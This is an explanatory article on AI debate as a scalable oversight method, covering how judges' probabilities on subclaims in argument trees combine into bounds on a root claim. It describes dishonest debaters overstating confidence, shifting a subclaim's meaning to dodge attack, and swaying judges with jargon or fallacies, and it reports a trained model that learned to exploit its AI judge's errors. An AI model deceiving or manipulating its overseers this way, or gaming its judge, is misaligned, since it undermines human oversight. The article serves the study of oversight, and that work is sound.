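# Combining judges' subclaim probabilities into a verdict in AI debate

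## Debate, argument trees and coherent probabilities

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that a human cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue about the answer, and a human judge, who knows less than either of them, decides which one wins. The systems train by playing this game repeatedly, with a reward for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The method rests on the conjecture that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If the conjecture holds, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth, even about matters the judge could never have worked out.

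Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the second or third statement would have missed a fact that mattered, so the debate runs until neither side can say anything more that would change the judge's mind. The debate also follows a single line of argument. Each debater picks the strongest reply available, so beaches and air fares never come up.

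Large claims also require recursion, in which the debaters split a disputed claim into parts, pick one part to dispute, and split that part in turn. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it, Bob points again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge can therefore catch a false total by doing some addition and testing whether one number is prime.

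The same narrowing can work on messier material. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system reviews the change and objects that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute moves to a single step inside that function, then to the behaviour of a software library, and finally to which version of the library the company runs. The judge looks up the version number without having read the program.

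Results with real judges are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a true and a false statement about a technology before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When weaker AI models judged, debate mostly gave no comparable gain. Training looks more promising. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. When a critic was added to argue against the model, the critic at first won nearly every time by writing longer replies. Once the experimenters capped the length of those replies, the judge stayed reliable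 for much longer than it had without a critic.

In both experiments, the judge ruled on one claim per debate. Another problem arises when a claim depends on several others and the judge has a separate opinion on each.

### An argument tree and its two kinds of doubt

An argument tree consists of a claim at the top, the root claim, with subclaims that support it, further subclaims that support those, and at the bottom the leaves, which the judge assesses directly. Here is a small one about an online shop:

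- **Root claim R:** The new checkout code charges every customer the right amount.
  - **Subclaim A:** The function that adds up a basket returns the right total before tax.
    - Leaf: On forty sample baskets, its total matches a hand calculation.
    - Leaf: The samples include every kind of discount the shop offers.
  - **Subclaim B:** The tax table is up to date.
    - Leaf: Its date matches the tax authority's latest notice.
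  - **Subclaim C:** Nothing alters the final amount on its way to the bank.
    - Leaf: In yesterday's log, the amounts sent and received agree on every order.

The judge does not see all of a large argument tree. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate experiments at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one debater can have the tree in mind while the other walks through it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent searches the tree and picks a leaf that turns out to be sound, the judge has some reason to trust the leaves that were not examined. The strength of that reason depends on whether the opponent could have found a flaw, which the judge cannot assume when arguments are obfuscated, because neither debater can locate their errors.

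A judge can doubt the root claim R on two grounds. Subclaim doubt is doubt about whether A, B and C are true. For example, the tax authority may have issued a new notice this morning. Support doubt is doubt about whether R is true even if all the subclaims are. The shop's code might compute the right amount and send it unaltered, but send it twice. Doubt is one minus the probability, so a judge who gives A a probability of 0.8 has a doubt of 0.2 about it, and a judge who thinks R would be 0.9 likely if A, B and C were all true has a support doubt of 0.1. Both kinds of doubt also apply lower in the tree. For example, there is support doubt about whether the function works in general, because it could handle forty baskets correctly and still fail on the forty-first.

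*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's report on experiments with human debaters, uses this division to define a flawed argument as one in which some answer in the tree is wrong or some node does not follow from its children. A dishonest debater gains by obscuring which of the two flaws the argument has. In an example from *Writeup*, an earlier account of the same research by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, the debater claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7) and argues, in part, that two primes lie between 5 and 10. If "between" excludes 5, the subclaim is false, because only 7 qualifies. If it includes 5, the subclaim is true, but the count for the lower half of the range already includes 5, so adding the two counts no longer gives the correct total. The debater wants to include 5 when the opponent attacks the subclaim and exclude it when the opponent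 attacks the step to the parent. Barnes and colleagues therefore let the opponent question an earlier copy of the debater, which does not know which of these the opponent will attack and so has to choose one meaning. In the later experiments, each round also included a question about support itself, namely which answer to the parent question is better given all the subclaims and answers presented.

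### Marginal, conditional and joint probabilities

In the mathematical model of Irving and colleagues, the judge returns one bit, true or false. This loses no information when counting primes, but it loses a lot in the shop example, because forty sample baskets are evidence, not proof. A judge restricted to yes or no says "yes" to A whether its probability is 0.8 or 0.999, and whoever assesses R cannot tell which it was. A "yes" to each of several subclaims also doesn't mean that they are likely to all be true together. The judge would say "yes" to each of three subclaims with probability 0.7, but if their failures never coincide, the probability that all three are true is only 0.1.

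Yes-or-no contests also reward exaggeration. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, the honest probability of a claim is 98%, but the dishonest debater says 99.99%. Such a claim turns out true 98 times in 100, and each time the higher figure looks better, so a debater trained to win as often as possible learns to overstate. Irving and colleagues had already suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated that confidence. They were cautious about the idea because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. They were also unsure whether settling one consideration at a time gives the right result when the considerations do not simply add.

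Numbers on a tree come in several kinds. Take only A and B, and suppose the judge spreads probability over the four ways they can turn out:

| | B true | B false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **A false** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The four inner cells are the joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of truth values. The totals at the edges are marginal probabilities. A has a marginal probability of 0.8, regardless of whether B is true. A conditional probability is the probability of one claim given that certain other claims are true or false. B has a probability of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 if A is true and 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 if A is false. Perhaps the judge reasons that a team that got the function right probably maintained the tax table properly too.

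The joint distribution determines all the other numbers, but different joint distributions can have the same marginals. For example, putting 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 in the four cells, in reading order, also gives 0.8 and 0.7. Which joint distribution is used can decide a debate. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a dishonest debater argues from two claims that, if both true, would defeat the honest answer. The honest debater has good independent grounds for that answer, and so knows that at least one of the claims is false, but has no idea which. Giving each claim a marginal probability of 0.5 does not show that they cannot both be true. The honest debater can show this by giving the first claim a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0 conditional on the first.

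For the root claim, the pieces fit together in one equation:

P(R) = Σ P(z) × P(R given z)

The sum runs over z, the eight combinations of truth values for A, B and C. The first factor represents the subclaim doubt. The second represents the support doubt and the chance that R is true even if some subclaims are false. Suppose the judge gives probability 0.5 to all three subclaims being true, and 0.9 to R in that case. This combination contributes 0.45 to P(R). The other seven contribute the rest, and they are harder to assess. For example, if the tax table is out of date, customers may still pay the right amount, provided the new rates match the old ones for everything the shop sells.

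Filling in the joint distribution is laborious because it has eight entries for three subclaims and 1,024 for ten. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one of the AI debaters supplies it at each step instead of the human, but their analysis still requires the number of subclaims under each parent to be small.

### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

A judge who assesses claims one at a time, perhaps days apart, is unlikely to derive the probabilities from a single joint probability table. Several judges working on different branches are even less likely to do so. The probabilities may therefore be inconsistent with each other.

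Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.8, B 0.7, and the combined claim "A and B" 0.3. A is false with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.3, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.5. "A and B" must therefore have a probability of at least 0.5. The conflict also shows up in the other cases, since "A but not B" must be 0.5 for A to total 0.8, and "B but not A" must be 0.4 for B to total 0.7. With the 0.3 for "A and B", these sum to 1.2, so the probability that both are false would have to be −0.2.

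A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one joint distribution matches all of them. The cells of a joint distribution are non-negative and sum to 1, so a coherent set satisfies the axioms of probability. Probabilities of 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for "A and B" are incoherent. Any figure from 0.5 to 0.7 for "A and B" would make them coherent, and so would some lower figures for A or B. The arithmetic doesn't show which of the three judgments was wrong, which is a problem for any method of repairing them.

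Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.85 to "A and B". These probabilities are coherent because a joint distribution matches them, with 0.85 for both being true and 0.05 for each of the other three cases. But if the function ignores one kind of discount and the tax rates changed last week, A and B are both false, even though the judge was confident of both. Inspecting the probabilities alone cannot establish their accuracy.

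A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the claims are true, so that 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are true. Checking this requires a record of many claims whose truth was later learned, so a single verdict cannot show whether a judge is calibrated. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A judge that gives 50% to every question in a set where half the answers are yes is calibrated but useless. A judge can also be calibrated overall while giving an incoherent triple of probabilities on one tree, because errors on other trees can offset the error there.

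The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* sets the practical goal of making human judges in debates calibrated enough to avoid serious mistakes in cases they could not otherwise judge. Evidence from forecasting is somewhat encouraging. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) cite evidence that brief training in probability improved people's forecasts of world events a year or more later, and they propose a similar search for "superjudges". Carro and colleagues found that judges who were highly confident after a debate were also more often right. This shows that stated confidence carries information, but not that judges are calibrated, since a judge who is right only 70% of the time when 90% confident could show the same pattern.

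In a debate, one side may be trying to shift the judge's probabilities, which is not usually a problem in forecasting. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues gave 369 people debates about detective puzzles, with one side's arguments rewritten using devices such as needless jargon, extra length or fallacies. Verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The study kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, though a system trained against the judge for a long time may have a larger one. In its May 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists how humans should rule on subclaims as an open problem, and warns that a small error rate is most dangerous when an AI system can choose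 where the errors fall.

An argument tree has many such places, because the debater who builds it chooses the subclaims as well as the rhetoric. We therefore need to know which verdicts on the root claim a judge's subclaim probabilities justify, and whether a dishonest debater can manipulate them.

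## Which probabilities are asked for, and how answers are rewarded

A judge can give probabilities for the q subclaims under one parent as q marginal probabilities, as a chain of conditional probabilities in which each answer takes the earlier subclaims into account, or as a full joint distribution.

Asking for marginals requires the fewest answers from the judge. In the shop example, the judge gives one probability each for the basket function (A), the tax table (B) and the transfer to the bank (C). These three probabilities don't show whether failures tend to occur together.

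A chain starts with the marginal probability of A, then asks for B given that A is true, then for C given that A and B are both true. Multiplying the answers gives the probability that all three hold:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying 0.8 and 0.75 from the earlier table by 0.83 for C gives a probability of about 0.5 that all three subclaims are true. The three marginal probabilities alone would not determine that figure. But this chain doesn't include the probabilities that apply when a subclaim is false. Even calculating the marginal probability of B requires the judge's probability for B if A is false. The judge gives 0.5, so the marginal probability of B is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

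In a complete chain, the judge gives a probability for each subclaim under every combination of truth values for the earlier ones. The number of questions doubles at each step, so the total for q subclaims is 1 + 2 + 4 + …, or 2^q − 1. The joint distribution contains the same information and requires the same number of probabilities, because its 2^q entries sum to 1 and the last one follows from the rest.

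| What the judge or debater gives | Answers for q subclaims | For 3 | For 10 | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals | q | 3 | 10 | How the subclaims depend on each other |
| Chain, assuming earlier subclaims true | q | 3 | 10 | Most cases in which a subclaim is false |
| Complete chain | 2^q − 1 | 7 | 1,023 | Nothing about the subclaims |
| Joint distribution | 2^q − 1 | 7 | 1,023 | Nothing about the subclaims |

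Even a joint distribution over the subclaims doesn't specify how strongly they support the parent claim, and specifying that can take another 2^q answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' mathematical model avoids these extra questions by assuming a fixed procedure that computes the parent's answer from the answers to its subclaims, but nobody has such a procedure for most claims in ordinary language.

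### Scoring the probabilities

Debaters who state probabilities need a reward that makes the honest figure their best choice. Rewarding wins encourages overstatement, as the example of 98% and 99.99% showed. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule and had debaters maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning. Under the rule they chose, KL distance, each debater scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. The difference between the two scores measures how much evidence the result provides for one debater over the other.

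For their example, natural logarithms give these scores:

| | If the claim is true (98%) | If the claim is false (2%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Says 98%** | −0.0202 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| **Says 99.99%** | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

Over 100 such claims, the exaggerating debater gains about 0.02 on each of the 98 true ones, or 2.0 in all. The debater loses 5.3 on each of the two false ones, or 10.6 in all, and finishes 8.6 behind.

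The same holds for any probability. If a claim is true with probability p and the debater reports r, the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The slope of this score in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p, zero when r equals p, and negative when r is above p. The debater therefore does best by reporting p.

Other proper scoring rules have the same best answer but punish errors differently. The quadratic rule's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. In the same example, the honest debater's expected penalty is 0.0196 and the exaggerator's is 0.0200, so training would give debaters almost no incentive to stop exaggerating. The logarithmic rule separates them much better, but its penalty for saying 100% and being wrong is infinite, so training would need to cap it. Exaggeration is also rarely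 punished under either rule, since a debater who overstates thirty independent claims of this kind has a 55% chance of never being wrong.

A bigger difficulty is that a scoring rule needs an outcome, and a debate usually has only the judge's opinion of a leaf. In two honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano partly expanded, the largest disagreement at the leaves was between roughly 100% and 96%. They noted that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable. The logarithmic rule illustrates why the threshold can be so high. If the honest debater says 99.99% and the opponent says 96%, the honest debater has the higher expected score only if the judge is more than 99.3% sure of the claim, so a judge who is 99% sure would reward the opponent.

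A proper scoring rule assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average score, but someone paid in money may shade an answer towards 50% to avoid a very bad payout. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, tested a remedy in which the quadratic score sets a person's chance of winning a prize instead of the size of a payment. They found evidence that this removed the distortion caused by people's attitudes to risk. The same method should work for a debater trained only to win, provided the score sets the probability of a win and the win doesn't automatically go to the better-looking figure.

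### Conditioning on earlier answers

Good scores for separate claims still do not show how the claims fit together. To address this, Barnes and Christiano's second rule requires that when a debater presents a series of questions with answers, both debaters answer each question assuming that debater's earlier answers are right.

Their example of two claims that cannot both be true is easier to follow with some content. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that the shop undercharges for delivery:

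- **D:** The basket function leaves out the delivery charge.
- **E:** No later step adds it.

The honest debater has seen bank records showing that customers paid the right amount, but has not read the code. Either the basket function includes delivery and no later step adds it, or the function leaves it out and a later step adds it. If the two arrangements seem equally likely, D and E each have a marginal probability of 50%.

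Those two marginals are accurate, but they don't show what the honest debater knows, which is that D and E can't both be true. The marginals would be the same if D and E were always both true or both false, and then the dishonest argument would succeed half the time. Under the conditioning rule, the honest debater gives D 50% and gives E 0% if D is true. The probability of both is 0.5 × 0 = 0, so the argument fails even though nobody has found out which claim is false.

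Under this rule, each debater gives only five answers for five claims, because everyone considers only the path on which the author has been right so far. Those answers are enough to assess an argument that needs every claim to be true, but not one that could survive a false claim. For example, an argument might rest on five separate tests of the checkout code and need only three of them to be sound. Assessing it requires probabilities for the cases in which some tests are unsound, and the single path leaves these out.

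### Who supplies the numbers

The original debate design by Irving and colleagues requires no probabilities, because the human only picks a winner. The rules that Barnes and colleagues had developed by late 2019 also ended in a choice, between a claim as it stood and the same claim with an objection added.

Probabilities still came in indirectly when a debate ended because a debater had conceded every objection. The instructions told the judge to assume that each objection would more likely than not have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was wrong, because what a judge can infer from a concession depends on how the debaters decide to concede. A debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to raise any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, even one that will probably fail. The 2020 rules required both debaters to state their probabilities openly and had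 the judge assess the claim at the end of the chosen path.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a later design, gives this work to one side. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each a probability, which can depend on the earlier subclaims. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The judge checks whether the new estimates fit the estimate for the parent claim, and in the last round rules on the claim that remains. The estimator's rewards depend on these checks, so its probabilities are eventually tested against a human ruling. In the formal model, the human rules only yes or no and never states a probability.

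At first, the estimator in this design gave a probability for each subclaim in turn, conditional on the results for the earlier ones. After each answer, a random draw marked the subclaim true with the stated probability and false otherwise. One run through q subclaims therefore needed only q answers, but the estimator had to be able to answer in any of the 2^q − 1 situations the draws could produce.

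In the 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the estimator gives the full joint distribution, but only the marginal probability of the subclaim that the prover selects goes to the next round. In the shop example, an estimator who gives A and B a 0.6 chance of both being true would be accountable for that figure when the judge or procedure checks the root claim. If the prover then selects B, the next round tests only B's marginal probability of 0.7. Giving the joint distribution takes more computation. For q subclaims, the bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of q × 2^(3q), which is about 1,500 for three subclaims and nearly 11 billion for ten.

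The difference between conditional and marginal probabilities also caused a mistake in the theory. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because its definition of a stable argument limited changes in conditional probabilities. The corrected definition limits changes in marginal probabilities. A conditional probability can change much more than the marginal does. For example, if A and B are both false with probability 0.1, then cutting the probability of C in that case from 0.9 to 0.4 lowers the marginal probability of C by only 0.05.

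### How to put the question to people

When humans supply the probabilities, their answers depend on how the question is asked. They can give a number directly, or they can use the ratio method, in which they judge which of two outcomes is more likely and by how much, then do the same for other pairs. Por and Budescu (2017), in *Eliciting subjective probabilities through pair-wise comparisons*, used the ratio method to obtain joint probabilities. They arranged the ratios in a table, took the geometric mean of each row, and derived the probabilities from those means.

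For the four combinations of A and B in the shop example, the judge would make six comparisons. "Both true" might be three times as likely as "only A", and six times as likely as "only B" or "neither". If all six ratios are consistent, the method returns the original 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the judge changes only the first ratio, from three to four, the ratios conflict. Scaling the row means to sum to 1 then gives about 0.63, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.10. The method spreads the conflict over the four results, which still form a joint distribution.

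Por and Budescu tested the method in two studies. In the first, people judged real combinations, such as a sunny day together with a rise in the stock market. In the second, they learned how often hypothetical pairs of events occurred and then estimated the probabilities. In both studies, ratio answers were significantly more accurate than direct ones. Por (2013) had found in four studies, reported in *Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities of joint and conditional events*, that direct answers were generally the least consistent and least accurate. In one of those four, more people chose to review their answers when asked directly, but reviewing didn't make the answers more accurate. People who were less comfortable with numbers did better with pairs.

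In a debate, an interested party often chooses the categories, and asking for ratios may also make it harder to influence a judge that way. Fan (2019), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities of Bounded Continuous Distributions*, asked people about quantities whose range could be divided into intervals in several ways. Ratio answers were more accurate than direct ones and depended less on where the divisions fell.

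The comparison most relevant to argument trees had more mixed results. Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, collected direct and ratio judgments of both future events and events with known distributions, then adjusted the answers to make them coherent. The adjustment improved accuracy in every case, but people were about equally overconfident in the two formats. Asking for ratios therefore does not remove overconfidence, the error that would do the most damage near 100%.

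Asking for a frequency instead of a probability may help more with that. In each of three experiments in *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy*, college students answered 40 two-option general-knowledge questions. Some gave the probability that their answer was right. Others estimated how many they would get right out of 100 questions about which they felt equally certain. The second group gave lower and less scattered figures, and claimed complete certainty less often. Lower figures help only people who were overconfident, but fewer claims of certainty would help under a logarithmic score.

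None of these experiments had a debater trying to mislead the people answering. The ratio method also becomes impractical as the number of subclaims grows, because comparing every pair of combinations takes 28 questions for three subclaims and more than half a million for ten. Each study supporting the method has an author who worked or studied at Fordham University, so the studies are not fully independent of one another.

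Another choice is whether questions should overlap. Any set of marginals is coherent by itself, and so is any chain, because each fits at least one joint distribution. If nobody had asked for the probability of "A and B", the judge whose 0.3 clashed with the other two figures would have been just as confused, but the inconsistency would not have shown.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, examined earlier experiments that used such overlaps. In two of them, 58 students rated four related statements on each of 60 topics. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. Thirty students saw the four statements spread out among other topics, and 28 saw them in a row. Someone who sees them in a row can answer the last one by adding the figures for Armstrong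 and Aldrin, whatever they know about the moon landing. Collins and colleagues found that giving more weight to coherent judges worked less well when the format made coherence trivial. Overlapping questions about an argument tree are therefore more informative if they are spaced apart.

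## What coherence alone implies for the root claim

Suppose the judge in the shop example gives only marginal probabilities: 0.8 for the basket function (A), 0.7 for the tax table (B) and 0.9 for the transfer to the bank (C). The probability that all three subclaims are true must then lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and its exact value depends on how the subclaims are related.

### Why doubts add

The conjunction (the claim that all three subclaims are true) can't be more probable than B, the least probable subclaim, so its probability is at most 0.7. The subclaims have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 of being false. The probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of these, 0.6, because the sum counts cases where several are false more than once. The probability of the conjunction is therefore at least 0.4.

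Both limits can occur. If, among 100 equally likely cases, A fails in cases 1 to 20, B in 21 to 50 and C in 51 to 60, all three are true in the remaining 40. If the failures overlap as much as possible, so that A fails in cases 1 to 20, B in 1 to 30 and C in 1 to 10, all three are true in the other 70. Weighted averages of the two arrangements have the same marginals and give every value between 0.4 and 0.7, with equal weights giving 0.55.

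For q subclaims with marginal probabilities p₁ to p_q, the same reasoning gives:

max(0, p₁ + … + p_q − (q − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(p₁, …, p_q)

The left side is one minus the total doubt, or zero if the total doubt is more than 1. So the doubt about a conjunction is at most the sum of the doubts about its parts.

These limits are implicit in work that George Boole published in 1854, and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935. The philosopher Ernest Adams later built a logic of uncertain premises based on adding the doubts about them. Its central theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits to Patrick Suppes, is that the doubt about the conclusion of any valid argument is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises. This is because the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only when at least one premise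 is false.

Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, add a partial converse. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion depends on every one of them, the doubt about the conclusion can equal the sum of the premises' doubts, or 1 if the sum is larger. So when an argument needs all its premises and has 1/ε of them, each with a doubt of ε, their probabilities no longer guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero. In the lottery paradox, for example, each of 1,000 tickets has a 99.9% chance of losing, but there is no chance that they all lose, because one must win.

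### Carrying doubts up a tree

A support doubt of 0.1, as before, lowers the bound on the probability of R further, to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Adding the 0.1 to the other doubts gives a slightly weaker bound of 0.3, but the addition is easier to repeat up a tree. Repeating it at every parent shows that the doubt about the root is at most the sum of all the leaf doubts and support doubts. The shop's tree has four leaves and four steps of support, so if each had a doubt of 0.01, the probability of R would be at least 0.92.

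Larger trees quickly lose this guarantee. With 100 leaves at 99% each and no support doubt, the leaf doubts sum to 1 and the lower bound is zero. The worst case is again a lottery, with 100 equally likely possibilities and a different false leaf in each. To guarantee the root a probability of at least 95%, every leaf would need a probability of 99.95%. A tree in which every claim has ten subclaims reaches 100 leaves after two levels and 100,000 after five.

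Even a small argument can run into this problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds up the doubts in part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The claim is that if an AI system enabled a new kind of cyberattack, its developer would notice and take the system offline within seven days. The paper gives illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to three subclaims, about noticing the attack, updating the safety case and shutting the system down. The doubts about these subclaims sum to 0.7, and the doubts about four supporting steps bring the total above 1, so the lower bound on the claim's probability is zero. To guarantee the claim a probability of at least 95%, each of the seven components would need about 99.3%.

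This lower bound holds whether or not the claims are independent, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as assuming independence. The doubts add up to the probability that at least one claim fails only if no two claims ever fail together, which is a strong form of dependence. If failures tend to coincide, the true probability is higher than the bound.

They also point out that adding a claim to a safety case always lowers the calculated confidence, so a more thorough argument can look worse than a careless one. This is less of a problem if the judge includes support doubt from the start. Suppose the judge has seen the forty sample baskets but not a list of the discounts they cover, and has a support doubt of 0.1 about the step to A. A new leaf stating that the samples include every kind of discount might add a doubt of 0.03 but cut the support doubt to 0.02, so the total doubt would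 fall from 0.1 to 0.05.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) raise a stronger objection to adding doubts. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, they no longer recommend it for general use, because it gives very low confidence at the top of a tree and largely ignores why each parent has several subclaims. In one of their examples, testing and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, both support the claim that a program has no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%. Adding the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves 85% confidence, which is less than testing gives alone.

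The mistake there is to assume that the parent claim needs both results. If either one is enough, the parent is at least 95% likely, which is the probability of the likelier result. In general, the probability that at least one subclaim is true lies between the largest of the subclaims' probabilities and their sum, capped at 1. Before choosing a formula, a judge therefore has to know whether the parent needs all of its subclaims, any one of them, or something in between.

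For the cases in between, Adams and Levine derive bounds that are tighter when the conclusion can tolerate more false premises. They imagine a telephone survey in which 1,000 people each say they are Democrats, with a doubt of 0.02 about each answer. Coherence allows the doubt that all 1,000 are Democrats to be as high as 1, but it limits the doubt that more than 900 are to 0.2. The expected number of false answers is 20. The second conclusion fails only if at least 100 answers are false, and if the probability of that were above 0.2, the expected number would be above 20. The same reasoning applies to a root claim that rests on five tests of the checkout code, with a doubt of 0.1 about each. If three sound tests are enough, the doubt from the tests is at most 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. If all five have to be sound, it can reach 0.5.

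Redundant checks can also help less than their number suggests. Suppose ten servers hold copies of the tax table and the claim is that all ten copies are identical. Comparing them in a chain takes nine comparisons, which with a doubt of 0.01 each leave a doubt of up to 0.09. Comparing every pair takes 45. If any copy differs from the others, at least nine of those comparisons are false, so the doubt is at most 0.45 / 9 = 0.05, a little over half the chain's bound for five times as many comparisons.

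### What an argument for the root leaves open

The root claim can be more probable than the conjunction of its subclaims, because the subclaims usually suffice for the root without being necessary. For example, customers may pay the right amount even when the tax table is out of date. So even if the probability that A, B and C are all true is at most 0.7, the probability of R can be higher than 0.7.

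With the judge's three marginals and the support doubt of 0.1, R can have any probability from 0.36 to 0.96. These two distributions reach the ends of the range:

| Case | Lowest P(R) | Highest P(R) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C true, R true | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| A, B and C true, R false | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Only A false | 0.2, R false | 0.2, R true |
| Only B false | 0.3, R false | 0.3, R true |
| Only C false | 0.1, R false | 0.1, R true |
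| **Total for R** | **0.36** | **0.96** |

The columns differ only in the probability of R if a subclaim is false, which the judge has not given. If the judge had no doubt that R follows from the subclaims, the upper limit would be 1.

A supporting argument can therefore fail completely without counting against its conclusion. If an honest debater defends a true claim with 100 leaves at 99% each, the lower bound of zero means only that the argument doesn't guarantee the root a probability above zero. A judge would be mistaken to treat zero as the root's probability.

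To push the probability of R down, someone has to argue for its opposite. Suppose the other debater offers two subclaims:

- **F:** Last week a customer paid £12 for a basket that should have cost £10.
- **G:** The new checkout code calculated that charge.

If F and G are both true, R is false. With probabilities of 0.8 for F and 0.7 for G, the probability that both are true is at least 0.5, so the probability of R is at most 0.5. Together, the two argument trees narrow the probability of R to between 0.36 and 0.5.

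The judge's probabilities can also conflict across two trees even when they are consistent within each one. If the judge gives 0.9 to both F and G, the probability of R can't be more than 0.2, but the first tree requires it to be at least 0.36, so at least one of the judge's numbers has to change.

Some false claims have no short refutation. The main results of Brown-Cohen and colleagues concern questions where the right answer, whichever it is, has a checkable argument. For other questions, a judge may have a good lower bound on the probability of some claims but no useful upper bound on the probability of others.

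### The general method

The formulas above cover simple combinations of subclaims. For more complicated ones, a general method finds the lowest and highest probability of the root claim over all joint distributions that match the judge's probabilities. Theodore Hailperin began developing it in 1965, and Nils Nilsson brought it into AI in 1986 under the name probabilistic logic.

The method uses one variable for each combination of truth values. The shop's four claims R, A, B and C have sixteen combinations, so there are sixteen variables, with these constraints:

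- No variable is negative, and all sixteen sum to 1.
- The eight in which A is true sum to 0.8, the eight in which B is true sum to 0.7, and the eight in which C is true sum to 0.9.
- The one in which all four claims are true is 0.9 times the sum of the two in which A, B and C are true.

The probability of R is the sum of the eight variables in which R is true. Its minimum under the constraints is 0.36 and its maximum is 0.96. Finding each bound is a linear program, which standard software can solve, because the constraints and the quantity to optimise use only sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers.

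Further answers from the judge add constraints. If the judge gives B a probability of 0.75 when A is true, the variables in which A and B are both true must sum to 0.75 times the sum of those in which A is true. The probability that A and B are both true is then 0.6, and the range for the probability that all three subclaims are true shrinks from 0.4–0.7 to 0.5–0.6. The range for R shrinks much less, to 0.45–0.95, because the judge still hasn't said how likely R is when a subclaim is false. A judge who is unsure of a number can give a range such as 0.7 to 0.9, which adds two inequalities.

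Knowing the logical relations between claims removes variables. In the earlier delivery example, the marginals alone allow any probability up to 0.5 that both of the dishonest debater's claims are true. But the two claims can't both be true, which removes that variable and makes the probability 0.

The program also tests coherence, because it has no solution if the judge's probabilities conflict. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) explain why in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, using a result they credit to Bruno de Finetti: a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the possible outcomes, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. For A, B and "A and B", the possible outcomes are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so that set is coherent, while 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 is incoherent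 because no weights produce it.

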